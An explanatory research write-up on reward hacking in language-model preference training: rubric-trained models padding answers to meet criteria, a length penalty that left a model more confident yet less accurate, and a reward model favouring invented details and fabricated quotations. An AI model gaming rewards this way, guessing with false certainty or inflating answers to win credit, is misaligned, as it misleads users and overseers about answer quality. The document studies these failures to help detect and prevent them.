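A program that compares answers with a known solution gives no credit for a wrong answer such as "It is Mercury, without any doubt", but it doesn't discourage the false certainty either. If right answers earn 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, whether it sounds confident or hesitant. "I don't know" earns nothing, so this reward encourages guessing.

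Developers could ask the model to state its confidence and subtract from its reward the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. On a guess with a 30% chance of being right, the model would lose 0.63 points on average if it claimed 95% confidence, but 0.21 if it claimed 30%. The model then earns more by stating its confidence honestly, but developers still need to know the right answers.

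The check must also be hard to pass without doing the task properly. The two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment did not meet this requirement.

Rubrics make it possible to reward answers to questions that a program can't mark, but a model may learn to raise its score without improving its answers. Lamparth and colleagues report evidence of this from Mahmoud and others (2026), who trained a model on rubric scores with GRPO, an algorithm that reinforces answers scoring above others to the same prompt. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers tended to satisfy more of them. There was no such link between length and the criteria that required something to be absent.

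Judges who did not use the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual accuracy, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. This rubric seems to have replaced the problem of rewarding a pleasing style with that of rewarding answers that cover a long list of required items. Similarly, models selected for persuasion made more claims.

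A weak judge can make this worse. When a weak language model applied the rubrics, a panel of stronger models rejected 39% of the newly credited items early in training and 65% later. The trained model got credit for meeting only part of a criterion or mentioning roughly the right topic. The comparison of overall quality was correlational and came from a single training run, so it doesn't show that rubrics usually have this effect.

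### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when developers penalize length during training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B served as the reward model, and they subtracted a penalty from its score:

$$\tilde R(x,y)=R(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{100}$$

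The 12 training runs used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds at each value. At λ = 8, the penalty was 8 points for each additional 100 tokens.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
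| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and did no harm on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. But on TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers, the model got more questions wrong while stating higher confidence in its answers. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right (0.65, down from 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5). A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have missed these problems.

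Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. The researchers call this reward bias substitution, in which reducing one bias leads training to reinforce another. They suggest that the penalty discouraged hedges, which lengthen answers, and that the reward model already favoured confident answers.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the damage. The researchers did not measure hedging, or test whether this reward model favoured confident answers over less confident ones of equal length. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 0.15, so about four-fifths of the increase in the gap between them came from lost accuracy. The model might also have refused more questions. The researchers did not measure this, but they think it is unlikely.

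The size of the damage is also uncertain. At the highest penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment used one small language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The penalty did not worsen every bias, as there was no significant change in how often the model gave up a correct answer when challenged.

The reward model has other weaknesses that training could exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Wang and others (2026), which found that the model favoured 10 of 17 tested features that a stronger language model rated unfavourably. These included invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation attributed to a named official.

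### Why a fixed set of answers is not enough

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't always show whether the correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The result of training also depends on which features tend to occur together in the starting model's answers, and a fixed set from another source doesn't contain that information.

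Their proof uses a simple model in which each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a true quality, and the original reward is the sum of all three. The correction removes length from the reward. If each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, the resulting changes are:

$$\text{change in confidence}=-\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta},\qquad \text{change in quality}=-\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

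Here ρ_LC is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers, and ρ_LQ is the correlation between length and quality. With β = 1 and ρ_LC = −0.5, removing the reward for length raises confidence by half a standard deviation. The table adapts the four cases in the proof, with signs chosen so that any change in confidence is an increase.

| In the starting model, longer answers are | Result of removing the length reward |
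|---|---|
| Worse, but equally confident | Quality rises and confidence stays the same |
| Worse and less confident | Quality rises, but so does confidence |
| Better and less confident | Quality falls and confidence rises |
| Better, but equally confident | Quality falls and confidence stays the same |

The four cases differ only in the starting model. They share the same reward model, correction and fixed test answers, so any score calculated from these must be the same in all four cases. Adding more kinds of answers to the fixed set would not make the scores differ.

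In these formulas, confidence changes because shorter answers were already more confident, and the change doesn't depend on how much the reward model rewards confidence. "Substitution" therefore covers both cases in which training optimizes for a second cue and cases in which that cue simply rises as the first falls.

Developers can solve this problem by comparing the trained model's answers with those of a model trained without the correction, and checking whether quality, confidence and other cues have changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison is enough to distinguish the four cases, a result that follows almost directly from how they define the cases. In practice, it is difficult to measure true quality and to choose which cues to track.

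Fixed tests still provide some information. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by a different Wen and others (2025), who trained ten reward models on data with varying amounts of error. Accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the reward models worked under best-of-N, and 0.61 under PPO training. Such a benchmark can help developers rule out poor reward models, but it can't show that a particular correction worked. If the fixed answers come from the starting model, developers can also estimate the result of training by giving high-scoring answers more weight. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

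### What 30 published remedies show

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it to another cue or making the model worse.

In five of the works, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the Huang correction and the method from *One Bias After Another*, the evidence comes from the new tests with five reward models. In a third, Park and others (2024) added a length penalty to DPO, and in one setting GPT-4's preference for the trained model's summaries fell from about 56% to 45%. They described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

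Another 12 works reported that the trained model improved, but measured too few other cues to rule out that it had substituted one cue for another. The remaining 13 did not isolate the remedy's effect on a trained model. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained model's answers were.

The remedies may still have worked. Many of these papers came out before Lamparth and colleagues proposed their standard, and some report large gains with shorter answers.

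### A test for exact figures

Exact figures would be a useful cue to test, because the evidence on whether raters reward them is still indirect. The procedure below could test any proposed remedy, such as adding training pairs in which the answer with the exact figure is the rejected one.

1. Choose 400 questions with known answers. For each, write a right and a wrong answer, and give each one version with an exact figure and another with a rounded one, such as 464 °C and over 400 °C for Venus. Keep the versions about equally long and make sure that every figure is true.

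2. Ask raters to choose between the exact and rounded versions of the same answer. About 780 independent votes would give an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference. If each rater casts 20 votes with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the test needs about 1,530. Then pair the rounded right answer with each version of the wrong one. If the wrong answer wins more often with an exact figure, the figure is helping it pass as right.

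3. Score the same pairs with the reward model before and after the remedy, and record how widely the scores vary, because a remedy that shrinks every difference weakens training without changing the ranking.

4. Train two starting models from different families without the remedy, and with it at a quarter, half, three-quarters and full strength. Four seeds per setting makes 40 runs. If a weaker version improves quality and the full version reduces it, the remedy was too strong. If every version reduces quality, it probably removed something useful.

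5. Give the trained models new questions with known answers. Count the exact figures in right and wrong answers separately, check whether the figures are true, and measure accuracy against the known answers. Also measure length, stated confidence, hedges, citations, technical words, agreement with the user and refusals.

6. Show new raters answers to questions that all the models got wrong, without revealing which model wrote each answer. Compare how often the raters accept the wrong answers from each model, and give them the same time and sources throughout.

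7. Set the criteria for success before training starts. For example, the remedy could pass if wrong answers contain fewer exact figures, raters accept fewer of them, accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point, and no other measured cue changes by more than it varies between seeds. If figures become rarer but accuracy falls and stated confidence rises, the remedy has replaced one problem with another. If accuracy falls and no other measured cue changes, the remedy has probably removed useful information, though the model may have started to use a cue that nobody measured.
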